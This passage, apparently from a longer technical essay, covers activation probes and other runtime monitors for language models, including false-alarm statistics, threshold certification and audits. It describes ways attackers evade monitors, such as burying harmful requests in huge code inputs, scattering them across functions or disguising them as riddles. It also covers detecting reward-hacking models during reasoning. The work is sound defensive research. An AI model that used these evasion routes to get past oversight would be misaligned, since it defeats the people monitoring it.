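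The rules also behave differently while the model is still generating text. The highest score so far can never fall, so an alarm based on it stands whatever comes next, but a running mean can fall after it has raised an alarm. If the first 10 tokens score 3 and the next 90 score −1, the mean is 3 after 10 tokens and −0.6 after 100. A check on the running mean would stop this answer at the start, although the whole answer would have passed. Leucker and Schallhart's objection to verdicts that a continuation could overturn applies here too.

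### Attacks inside a million tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these rules on inputs far longer than 1,000 tokens. They used probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, and set the thresholds on other short prompts. When setting the thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

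For the long tests, they surrounded harmful requests with whole code repositories. The request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They built harmless inputs in a similar way from ordinary coding requests, with an average length of over 900,000 tokens. The main results were:

| Probe and rule | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
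| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe, learned weights | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| 20-part probe, maximum | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe, maximum of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The miss rates fit a set of 231 attacks, of which the mean would have caught two and the selected probe all but seven.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but a long prompt can still dilute an attack because the probe divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens. Suppose it gives each of 20 attack tokens 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. The attack then gets 67% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.2% in a 900,000-token prompt. The selected probe also learns weights, but it applies them only within windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest window score.

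Taking the maximum does not by itself explain the 82% false-alarm rate. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with rolling windows and then used single-token maximums in the test, it missed 1.73% of attacks and flagged 1.85% of harmless inputs. The maximum seems to work only with a probe that rarely gives a stray token a high score. The thresholds also came from short prompts, so higher ones might have made some of the probes with many false alarms usable. An attention probe trained on long inputs missed 1.34% of attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless inputs, but took 22 times as much compute to train.

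Another test used conversations that began harmlessly and became malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed 26.25% of these, a far higher rate than for the attacks buried in code. It also flagged 11.48% of the harmless conversations written to resemble the malicious ones. The mean missed 63.32% of the malicious conversations, a lower rate than for the buried attacks.

### Stray words and mismatched rules

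He and colleagues studied the stray high scores. Their probes were built to detect help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and harmless questions from biologists contain many of the same terms. They averaged the scores over windows of 16 tokens and then, during training, averaged the eight highest windows instead of relying mostly on the highest. They also penalised uneven scores on harmless texts. These changes raised the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate by 35.55% compared with earlier probes that score a text as it grows.

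A single extreme score can be enough to meet the eight-window requirement, because neighbouring windows overlap and all eight can contain the same token. The benefit was also much smaller on the high-stakes datasets of McKenzie and colleagues, whose texts have around 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 in the weapons data.

The rule for choosing which tokens to score should also be the same when a probe is used as when it was trained. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) took probes fitted at the last token and scored each text by the maximum over all its tokens. The AUROC fell in all six cases, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. A direction that separates true from false at the end of a sentence may give meaningless scores in the middle of it.

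Averaging over tokens still works well for some purposes. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that, on unfamiliar data, probes on the average over an answer's tokens did better than probes on its last token, which did no better than probes on a randomly chosen token. That study concerned how far to trust an answer, which is a property of the whole answer. But a cyberattack request can be a small part of a text, and averaging then hides it.

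### Before the answer or while the model writes it

For the assistant with a reviewer, the natural time to read the request is at its end, before the model has written anything. A check then can prevent an answer instead of only withholding one already written. According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), this early timing is the main advantage of probes for detecting made-up facts. On all but the smallest models, the model's confidence in its own output detected them at least as well as a probe, but that confidence can't be measured until the model starts to answer.

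The purpose of some requests becomes clear only in the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to put it together, which a check on the prompt could miss. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals food flavourings or answer in riddles, which a check on the answer alone could miss.

They therefore replaced separate checks on the prompt and the answer with one that judged the growing answer together with its prompt. These checks were language models, not probes, but probes raise the same question of what to read. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. At the old rate they would have found about 4 in the new system, so the difference is only weak evidence that it is safer. The only attack on the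 new system that worked on every test question took 100 hours to find, while the four on the old system took an average of 27 hours each, which also suggests that the new system is harder to attack.

Training a probe to score an answer as it is being generated runs into the same problem as the two sentences about Bruce Darnell. The labels describe whole exchanges, so if two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training labels this shared beginning 1 in one example and 0 in the other. The probe then learns to score it 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet and a check should not flag it.

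Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting each token's error in training by e^*z*, where *z* is the token's average score over the last 16 tokens. A token with *z* = 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with *z* = −4. Low scores on the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange therefore add little to the training error, as long as the probe scores the harmful part high. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a great deal. In use, they replace the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, so that the software has to store only one number between tokens.

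Labels that mark where the harm begins seem to improve a detector's timing more than its detection rate. In *Run One, Get Two* (2026), a detector called ToRA caught 83.6% of 813 unsafe answers at a false-alarm rate of 5%, with a median delay of 5 tokens. In a small pilot without such labels, it caught 85.0%, but the median delay was 25 tokens. If customers can read the answer as it appears, the extra 20 tokens may contain the harmful part.

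Waiting for confirmation also delays the alarm. With the false-alarm rate held to 1%, ToRA's median delay was 8.3 tokens, compared with 17 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard model. ToRA raises an alarm at the first score above its threshold, while the guard model requires two unsafe tokens in a row, which may explain part of the difference. An engineer who chooses the faster rule has to set a threshold that allows for repeated testing, since every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) sets it from the highest score that each safe answer reaches at any point.

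The best moment to check may also differ between models. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained versions of three models to exploit flaws in how their work was graded, then used classifiers to score every token while the models reasoned. Llama's scores were highest early in the reasoning and then declined, Qwen's rose towards the end, and Falcon's pattern depended on how much of its training data showed the behaviour. The classifiers had learned to tell the altered version of each model from a normal one, so the scores may partly show when the two versions differ rather than when the model is exploiting a flaw. Even so, a check that read only the first hundred tokens might work on Llama but miss most of the signal in Qwen.

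## How often will a check on a statistical variable raise a false alarm?

The condition r < y is true after every correct run of the division program. A computer can test it a billion times without a false alarm, so a single failure shows that something is wrong. The same holds for any correctly stated and evaluated assertion. *ET*, a guide to the Eiffel programming language, uses this fact to explain why programmers may switch assertions off, since a correct program gives the same results without them.

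A probe score above the threshold is evidence of a violation, but not proof, because some acceptable cases also score that high. Suppose the routing code for the assistant with a reviewer works perfectly for a month. The internal check would still withhold some answers, all of them because of false alarms. The company needs to know how many false alarms to expect, and it can't work that out from the false-alarm rate of a single test alone.

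### Repeated tests

Suppose a test raises a false alarm on an acceptable case with probability *p*. It stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 5%, this gives:

| Number of tests | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

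Much smaller rates also add up over many tokens. If a check raised a false alarm on one token in 10,000, independently for each token, about 4.9% of acceptable 500-token requests would trigger at least one.

Tests on the same request are seldom independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Without independence, the chance of at least one false alarm can be anywhere from *p* to *np* (or to 1, if *np* is larger). It can't be below *p*, because the first test alone raises a false alarm that often. The upper limit is the sum of the separate chances, as with the activation ranges. For ten tests with a 5% rate each, the rate per request is 5% if they always fire together and 50% if no two ever fire on the same request.

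The false alarm rate per token or per step therefore isn't enough to determine the rate per request. If each of ten tests is set to 0.5%, the rate per request is at most 5%, but if the tests tend to fire together, the 0.5% limit is stricter than necessary and causes them to miss violations. *When Do Model Internals Help?* avoids this by choosing the threshold from the highest score in each acceptable request.

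False alarms from different checks on the same case add up too. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "availability cost" for how much a monitor reduces a system's ability to do its job. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) measured this for a landing vision system that made errors on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, but each one raised the availability cost, which reached about 0.3.

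### How many cases certify a threshold?

A simple way to set a threshold is to collect labelled acceptable cases and pick the lowest score that no more than 5% of them exceed. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each. Only about half of the thresholds had an actual false-alarm rate below 5%. The others were too low because their samples happened to contain too few high scores.

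Certifying a threshold means showing, with a stated confidence, that its true false-alarm rate is no higher than some limit. Suppose an engineer has *n* independent acceptable cases and sets the threshold at the highest of their scores. Let *c* be the score that exactly 5% of all acceptable cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if it is below *c*, which happens only if all *n* scores are below *c*. Each score is below *c* with probability 0.95, so the chance of this is 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence it must be at most 5%:

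0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 5.10%,  0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.85%.

The engineer therefore needs at least 59 cases. With fewer, choosing another threshold would not help, because a lower one raises more false alarms and nobody can tell how much higher a safe one would have to be. With 50 cases, for example, there is a 7.7% chance that none comes from the top 5%, and the sample then does not show how high those scores go.

For a limit α on the false-alarm rate and a permitted chance δ of being wrong, the minimum is

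*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Acceptable cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The cases must be independent, so 59 tokens from one request don't count as 59 cases. The same requests with a few words changed don't count either.

Nuclear engineers call this rule Wilks' formula and have used it in safety assessments since the early 1990s. Fewer cases are needed if the distribution of scores is assumed to have a particular shape. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) makes such an assumption for a dataset with only 31 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer. The general rule would require 59 cases to limit the share missed to 5%.

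The assumption can be badly wrong, though. In *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017) repeatedly drew 30 values from a lopsided distribution and estimated the chance of exceeding a limit as if the distribution were a bell curve. 71% of the estimates were below the true chance of 5%.

Certification also lowers the detection rate. By the earlier argument about recorded maxima, a new acceptable case has only a 1/60 (1.7%) chance of exceeding the highest of 59 scores, so the threshold is usually much stricter than the 5% limit requires. The threshold also varies a lot from sample to sample. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated samples of 59 values. One unusual acceptable request could put the threshold above most violations. With more cases, the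 engineer can ignore a few of the highest scores. With 100 cases, for example, the second-highest score can serve as the threshold and still certify a 5% limit.

### Monitoring with a guarantee

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a method called risk control to set such thresholds for language models. Their monitor scores an answer step by step and raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. They count false alarms per answer, not per step, so the rate already accounts for repeated tests. The weaker of their two guarantees limits only the average false-alarm rate.

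Suppose a threshold raises alarms on *k* of *n* acceptable answers in the calibration data (the labelled cases used to set it). For a limit ε, the weaker version chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

For a 5% limit, 19 cases with no alarms are enough, because 1/20 is 5%. This limit applies to the average over all the calibration samples that an engineer might have drawn. If many companies each set a threshold from 19 cases, their average false-alarm rate would be at most 5%, but the chance that a single company's true rate is above 5% could be as high as 0.95¹⁹, or 38%.

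The stronger guarantee limits this chance, as the 59-case rule does. An engineer might require that the rate be within the limit for 95% of possible calibration samples. This takes more data and usually gives a threshold that is harder to cross, so the monitor detects less.

Both guarantees depend on the calibration cases being like the ones the monitor will check. The weaker one needs them to be exchangeable, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that this guarantee averages over both the calibration data and the new case. The 59-case rule needs the stronger condition that cases are independent, because it multiplies their probabilities. The general theorem in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) also requires that making the threshold stricter never increases the loss. False alarms from a single threshold meet this condition, since raising the threshold can't create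 new alarms.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) points out that only the calibration and test data must come from the same distribution. The company could therefore fit its probe to requests written by GPT-4o and still certify a threshold, as long as it calibrated on labelled requests from its own customers.

In most of the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, the scores came from separate models that judged the text. One experiment monitored solutions that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B wrote to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Both versions of the method kept false alarms within their limits and flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps on average. More elaborate monitors based on repeated statistical tests found more wrong solutions, but later.

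The guarantee on false alarms doesn't ensure that the monitor detects many violations. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate model's scores with Mistral's own confidence in its words, the detection rate near a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to around 50%. An engineer can use the same method to limit missed violations instead, but a weak signal then produces many false alarms.

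### An audit of four monitors

Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud tested whether probes with good AUROCs also made good alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, starts from a "contract" of eight parts that anyone who makes a claim about a monitor should state:

| Part | What it fixes | For the assistant with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | the property or event to detect | the request is high-stakes |
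| Observability | what a monitor without activations could read at the same moment | the request and the company's instructions |
| Identity | which examples count as the same case, and so must not appear in both calibration and test data | rewordings of one request |
| Timing | when the check reads the score | before the answer goes out |
| Unit | the alarm unit | one request |
| Comparator | the rival monitor without activations, with its data and computation | a classifier that reads the text |
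| Calibration | the cases and the rule that set the threshold | at least 59 acceptable requests for a 5% limit |
| Cost | delay, memory, review work and harm from stopping things | reviewers' time and late answers |

Meyer's contracts divide obligations between a caller and a component, while Gao's contract lists the conditions under which a measured rate is meaningful. If a condition changes, using the old rate requires new evidence or an argument that it still applies. Guerin and colleagues had similarly argued that a monitor's results hold only for one model and one application.

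Gao also separates three claims. The weakest is that a probe can read a property from activations. A stronger one is that a probe on activations does better than a rival monitor with the same information. The strongest is that a threshold fixed in advance keeps false alarms within the limit on new cases and still detects enough violations. Gao counts 80% as enough, and describes this figure as a choice for the audit, not a universal standard.

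The audit covered four tasks:

- recognising high-stakes requests, with data from McKenzie and colleagues
- predicting whether the small model Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, before it wrote anything
- predicting whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's output, using a test environment called AgentDojo
- predicting whether an agent would fail a task in business software, before each action in its web browser.

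For each task, Gao compared a monitor that used text and other visible information, one that used activations and one that combined them. The thresholds were certified with 95% confidence for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. Each pair of figures below gives the false-alarm rate and then the detection rate on test cases:

| Task and monitor | AUROC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes: text | 0.940 | 0.3%, 37.7% | 5.0%, 66.6% |
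| High-stakes: activations | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| High-stakes: combined | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| Refusal: text | 0.899 | 4.7%, 61.3% | 11.8%, 74.1% |
| Refusal: activations | 0.934 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| Refusal: combined | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo: text | 0.786 | 2.7%, 5.3% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| AgentDojo: activations, last token | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
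| AgentDojo: combined | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| AgentDojo: activations, average over tokens | 0.922 per attempt | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10.5% |
| Browser tasks: activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations clearly helped on the first two tasks. At the 5% limit, adding them to the text monitor raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests and by 11 points for refusals. At the 10% limit, the gains were 8 and 4 points, and the 8-point gain could be due to chance. However, the text monitor for high-stakes requests used only the words of the request, so the gain might have been smaller with a language model reading the same text.

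Gao reports that 207 of the 969 test requests in the refusal data also appeared in the training set. On the remaining 762, the combined monitor's detection rate was still 8 points higher than the text monitor's at the 5% limit. No monitor in the table reached 80% detection, even where the AUROC was above 0.95.

On AgentDojo, Gao had an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B attempt each case ten times. An alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case, and an alarm on any unsafe attempt counted as a detection. The probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

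A variable can rank cases well and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose there are 100 acceptable cases and 100 violations. Six acceptable cases score above every violation, and the other 94 score below every violation. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold low enough to catch one violation also raises six false alarms. If the limit is five false alarms, the detection rate is zero. AUROC gives equal weight to every pairing of an acceptable case with a violation, whereas the detection rate under a low false-alarm limit depends heavily on the few highest-scoring acceptable cases. Ten attempts per case make this worse, because each case gets ten chances to produce an unusually high score.

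Gao also trained a refusal probe for the low false-alarm range. Its AUROC was lower than the original probe's (0.918 instead of 0.934), but at the 10% limit it detected more refusals (81.1% instead of 77.8%) and raised fewer false alarms. This was exploratory, as Gao had already seen the test results, and a version trained for the 5% limit did worse than the original. Still, it shows that the probe with the highest AUROC can be the worse alarm.

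The thresholds for the 10% limit on AgentDojo failed in another way. The other three monitors raised false alarms on 18.7% to 20.0% of the test cases with a safe attempt. For the probe on the last token, the threshold was the fifth-highest score of 100 calibration cases. If the test cases had come from the same distribution, about 5 in 101 of them should have exceeded it, or 3.7 of the 75, but 14 did. Gao calculates that the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.17%, so the test cases almost certainly differed from the calibration cases. The model and the code were the same, but the tasks were new. The certificate was mathematically sound, but it relied on the false assumption that both sets of cases came from the same distribution.

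An average false-alarm rate can also hide a higher rate on some kinds of task. At the 5% limit, both of the text monitor's false alarms were on tasks involving the messaging program Slack, so its false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on those tasks.

For the browser tasks, Gao had only 23 independent acceptable cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit, and therefore set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms because it never raises any alarm, and Gao rightly does not count this as a success.

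Some of these results rest on few cases. Before the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases on AgentDojo but got only 38, so the audit labels that evidence insufficient. With none of 38 detected, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 9%. Making ten attempts per case is a stress test for systems that retry, and other numbers of attempts gave very different results. With one attempt per case and a new threshold, the text monitor detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts.

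The AgentDojo and browser tests used one layer of one fairly small model, and the other two tests reused data whose earlier results Gao had already seen. The four tasks also aren't a random sample, so the audit can't show how often probes fail as alarms in general. It does show that a high AUROC is not enough to conclude that a probe will work as an alarm.

### What share of the alarms is correct?

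Even an accurate false-alarm rate doesn't tell the reviewers how far to trust an alarm. That also depends on how common violations are. Suppose the assistant has a million answers about to go out without review, and one request in a thousand is high-stakes. Suppose too that the check performs like Gao's combined monitor at the 5% limit, with a detection rate of 64.24% and a false-alarm rate of 0.66%. Then:

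| | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 1,000 | 642 |
| Acceptable | 999,000 | 6,593 |

Of about 7,200 alarms, 642 (9%) are correct. Reviewers would read about 11 stopped answers for each one that needed review, and 358 high-stakes answers would still go out unreviewed.

In general, if π is the share of requests that are violations, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

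π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Gao's rates fit a test set of 302 high-stakes and 302 acceptable cases, in which the monitor raised 194 correct alarms and 2 false ones, so 99% of its alarms were correct. That share falls to 9% in the example only because high-stakes requests are much rarer there.

The 9% is uncertain. With 2 false alarms in 302 cases, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08% to 2.4%. If the other figures are right, between about 3% and 45% of alarms would be correct. The test cases also came from various medical specialties, but the assistant's customers would ask about many other things.

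Security engineers met this problem in the 1990s, when they built systems to detect intruders in computer networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems because intrusions are rare. The assistant's figures show the same pattern. Perfect detection would raise the share of correct alarms from 9% to only 13%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to 49%. But certifying that lower rate, 0.066%, with 95% confidence would take about 4,540 independent acceptable cases, and Gao had 69 for this task.

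Improving the routing code makes each alarm less likely to be correct. If the code missed so few high-stakes requests that they made up only one in 10,000 unreviewed requests, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct. A failure of the assertion r < y, however rare, would still indicate a bug.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. If responding to a correct alarm gains *g* on average and responding to a false one loses *h*, the alarms do more good than harm when more than *h* / (*g* + *h*) of them are correct. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculated this break-even share for monitors that interrupt a model's reasoning with an expression of doubt. For Llama-3.1-8B, which often abandoned correct reasoning when interrupted, at least 56% of the alarms had to be correct. Another model could benefit even if more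 than 70% of them were false. For the assistant, a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and delays an answer, so 9% might be acceptable if a missed request could cost somebody their savings.

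## What do checks cost, and which ones stay on in production?

A threshold matters only if someone leaves the check running, and programmers have argued since the 1960s about whether to remove checks before releasing software. In that decade Hoare worked at Elliott Brothers, a British computer manufacturer, on a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) for the language Algol 60. Whenever a program used an element of an array, the compiled code first tested that the element existed. A request for element 101 of a 100-element array therefore produced an error message instead of reading or overwriting unrelated memory.

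The tests slowed programs down noticeably. In his 1980 Turing Award lecture, Hoare recalled that the company later asked its customers whether they wanted the option to switch them off in production. All of them said no, because they knew how often such errors happened in production and how disastrous an undetected one could be. The blog post *hints on programming language design by car hoare quick summary* quotes his comparison of someone who switches off the tests in production to a sailor who wears a life jacket to train on dry land and takes it off at sea.

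Many programmers remove assertions before shipping. Hoare found that teams at Microsoft often did this, partly for speed and partly so that customers would not see a confusing error report in the middle of their work.

Some checks are too slow to keep in production. A program can find a name in a sorted list of a million names with about 20 comparisons by halving the range at each step. Asserting that the list is sorted takes 999,999 comparisons, about 50,000 times as many. Testing an array index takes at most two, however long the array is. LLVM, which maintains a widely used C++ library, grades the library's checks on this basis. It recommends that most projects use the library's "fast" mode in production, which contains only security-critical checks whose running time is short and does not grow with the amount of data.

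### Bounds checks at Google

Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports an average slowdown of 0.30% from such checks across most of the company's server software. The checks uncovered over 1,000 bugs, some more than ten years old, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. The rate of crashes from forbidden memory accesses fell by 30% after Google added the checks, though other changes in the same months may have contributed.

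The checks slow programs only slightly, partly because the compiler deletes any check it can prove redundant. Engineers also found one needless check whose removal cut the average slowdown from 0.35% to 0.30%. Very few programs seem to have slowed down far more than the average. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025), as quoted by Sutter, reports that only five services opted out entirely and that programmers bypassed the checks in just seven places.

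Google turned the checks on in stages, first in tests, where they exposed hundreds of bugs, then in pre-production systems, and then in production over several months. The concern was outages, which can happen when a program stops on a bug that it used to run through. False alarms were not a concern, because a failed bounds check always means a bug.

### Four settings for one assertion

In C++26, whoever builds the program chooses what each contract assertion does. *Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable* (Neațu, Alexandrescu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the four evaluation semantics that the standard defines. Two of them use a handler, a function that runs after a violation and can write a report. The third column below shows what each of the four does with the division program's precondition y > 0 when y is 0, and the last column gives the nearest equivalent for an internal check.

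| Setting | If the condition is false | Dividing by 0 | Internal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | nothing, as the program does not test it | loops forever | off |
| Observe | calls the handler and continues | reports, then loops forever | log only |
| Enforce | calls the handler, then stops | reports, then stops | block with a report |
| Quick-enforce | stops immediately | stops | block at once |

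The first use of these contracts is in the standard library's own bounds checks, according to Dargo (2026), in *C++26*.

The equivalence is loose in two ways. Enforcement in C++ normally ends the whole program, although a handler can throw an exception to pass control to recovery code. The assistant with a reviewer would withhold one answer and keep serving everyone else. The reasons for stopping without a report also differ. A C++ program with corrupted memory may be unable to run its handler safely, but the software that logs a probe's alarms runs outside the network and doesn't have this problem. A company might still block an answer without a report for privacy, because a useful report contains what the customer wrote. Gao recommends strict access control and minimal retention for such logs.

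The setting can change from one evaluation to the next. Doumler and colleagues point out that a program may observe every tenth evaluation of an assertion and ignore the other nine. This sampling is enough to estimate how often a check fails, but it misses nine violations in ten.

### May an author forbid the off switch?

The committee approved C++26 in March 2026 by 114 votes to 12, with 3 abstentions. Sutter attributes the opposition mainly to contracts. Romania's national standards body, for example, complained that a programmer can't mark an assertion as always on.

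Neațu and colleagues argue that for some conditions, continuing after a violation is a defect under any build settings. The programmer who writes a function knows which conditions these are, but someone else may choose the settings. Careful programmers therefore write the condition twice, as a contract and as an "if" statement, and the two copies can become inconsistent. Readers have to audit the build to know whether an assertion is active or has no more effect than a comment. Many large projects, including Mozilla's browser engine and Google's Abseil library, already have their own always-on checks for this reason. Neațu and colleagues proposed adding a marker, such as an exclamation mark after the keyword, that rules out "ignore" and "observe".

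Doumler and colleagues think an "if" statement can serve until a later standard adds such a marker. Their main objection is to the more drastic remedy of abolishing "ignore". They predict that programmers would then write only assertions they already knew ran quickly, or delete assertions after development to regain speed, and that users would leave slow libraries for faster ones.

The two sides also disagree about programs whose parts are built with different check settings. If two parts share a function and only one was built with checks on, a simple compiler may keep either version. Doumler and colleagues reply that the worst outcome is an unchecked assertion, which is no worse than having no assertion. That is true only if nobody relied on the check, because a programmer who believes a precondition is always enforced may leave out an "if" statement they would otherwise have written.

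In November 2025 the language design subgroup agreed to look for a solution in time for C++26. By 7 March 2026 no proposal had won consensus, and *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?* (Neațu, 2026) suggested postponing contracts altogether. The committee kept them and added no features at its last meeting, so C++26 has no such marker. In June 2026 the committee added contracts for virtual functions (functions that a derived type can redefine) to the draft of the next standard, C++29 (Sutter, 2026, *Trip report*).

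I would expect the same dispute over internal checks wherever one team builds a probe and another runs the product.

The check might run on the assistant's website but not in its phone app, which has different settings. If the company has promised customers that every high-stakes request gets a review, keeping that promise depends on a setting, and Neațu and colleagues' argument for hard-coding the check is strong. An off switch does little harm for a probe that only helps engineers find faults in the routing code.

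### A period of logging only

A company can run a check on real traffic and only record the alarms before letting it block anything. During this period, false alarms don't delay customers' answers, and the company learns how many alarms its reviewers would face at each threshold.

When violations are rare, the false-alarm rate is easy to estimate without labels. In the earlier example, the check raised 7,235 alarms on a million answers, or 0.72%. If at most one request in a thousand is high-stakes, real violations account for at most 0.1 percentage points of this. The false-alarm rate is therefore between about 0.62% and 0.72%.

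The detection rate is much harder to estimate, because it depends on violations that raised no alarm. In the example, there are 358 of these among 992,765 silent requests, or about one in 2,770. A reviewer who reads 1,000 silent requests at random has a 70% chance of finding none. By the same reasoning as the 59-case rule, finding none in 1,000 shows with 95% confidence only that at most 0.3% of silent requests are violations. There could still be about 2,970 misses in addition to the 642 detections, so the detection rate could be as low as 18%. Reviewers would have to read about 28,000 silent requests to find ten misses.

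The company could add invented violations to the traffic and count how many the check catches, but the result would apply only to violations like the invented ones. Logging also can't show how people react to being blocked, since an attacker who gets an answer has no reason to try another wording. While the check only logs, every high-stakes answer it flags still goes out without review.

### What a probe costs to run

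Probes barely slow a model down, so the usual reason for removing assertions hardly applies to them. A probe that computes a weighted sum of 4,000 activations does 4,000 multiplications per token. A language model with 8 billion parameters (the multipliers learned in training) does roughly 8 billion, or two million times as many.

The software also has to copy the activations out of the model. In Gao's test on a 7-billion-parameter model, copying one layer added no measurable delay when the model processed one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it processed eight together. These figures exclude the probe's own arithmetic. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) timed the reading step at 0.10 to 0.23 milliseconds per request in models that accept images and text. An independent audit of the request took 59.7 to 223.4 milliseconds,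 at least 260 times as long.

Monitors that read text can cause delays a customer would notice. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), the median response time of Gemma-4-31B was 46.8 seconds without a monitor. It rose by 17% with a monitor that ran alongside the model, and by 48% with one that reviewed the finished draft.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. The probes were slightly less accurate. The selected probe had an error score of 2.64%, compared with 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a measure that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

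Training a probe can be expensive, though. Kramár and colleagues' 22-fold increase for long inputs came from repeatedly moving data in and out of the processors' own memory, which could not hold the full training set. With 4,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 8 gigabytes. The increase applies each time a company trains a probe, not each time a customer sends a request.

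### Spending more on the hard cases

A cascade combines a probe, which takes little compute, with a language model, which is more accurate. The probe scores each request against two thresholds. The software passes requests that score below the lower threshold and raises an alarm for those above the upper one. For scores in between, it runs the language model and uses that result.

One such cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. At a separately reported setting, the probe passed 8% of requests to the model, and the combined error was lower than that of either alone. The error bars are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Beyond the best point, passing more requests to the model made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was more accurate than the model on cases where the probe's confidence was high.

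The language model can't correct the probe's mistakes on cases that aren't sent to it. If the probe scores 10% of violations below the lower threshold, the cascade misses at least those 10%, however good the language model is.

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) build the cascade into the probe itself. Their probe starts with an ordinary weighted sum of activations and stops there if the score is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise it adds terms that multiply pairs of activations, then groups of three, and so on up to five, stopping once the score is clear enough.

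Products can express conditions that a weighted sum can't. Suppose two neurons each output 0 or 1, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is on. No weighted sum with a single threshold separates these cases from the others, but *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 2*a*₁*a*₂ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise.

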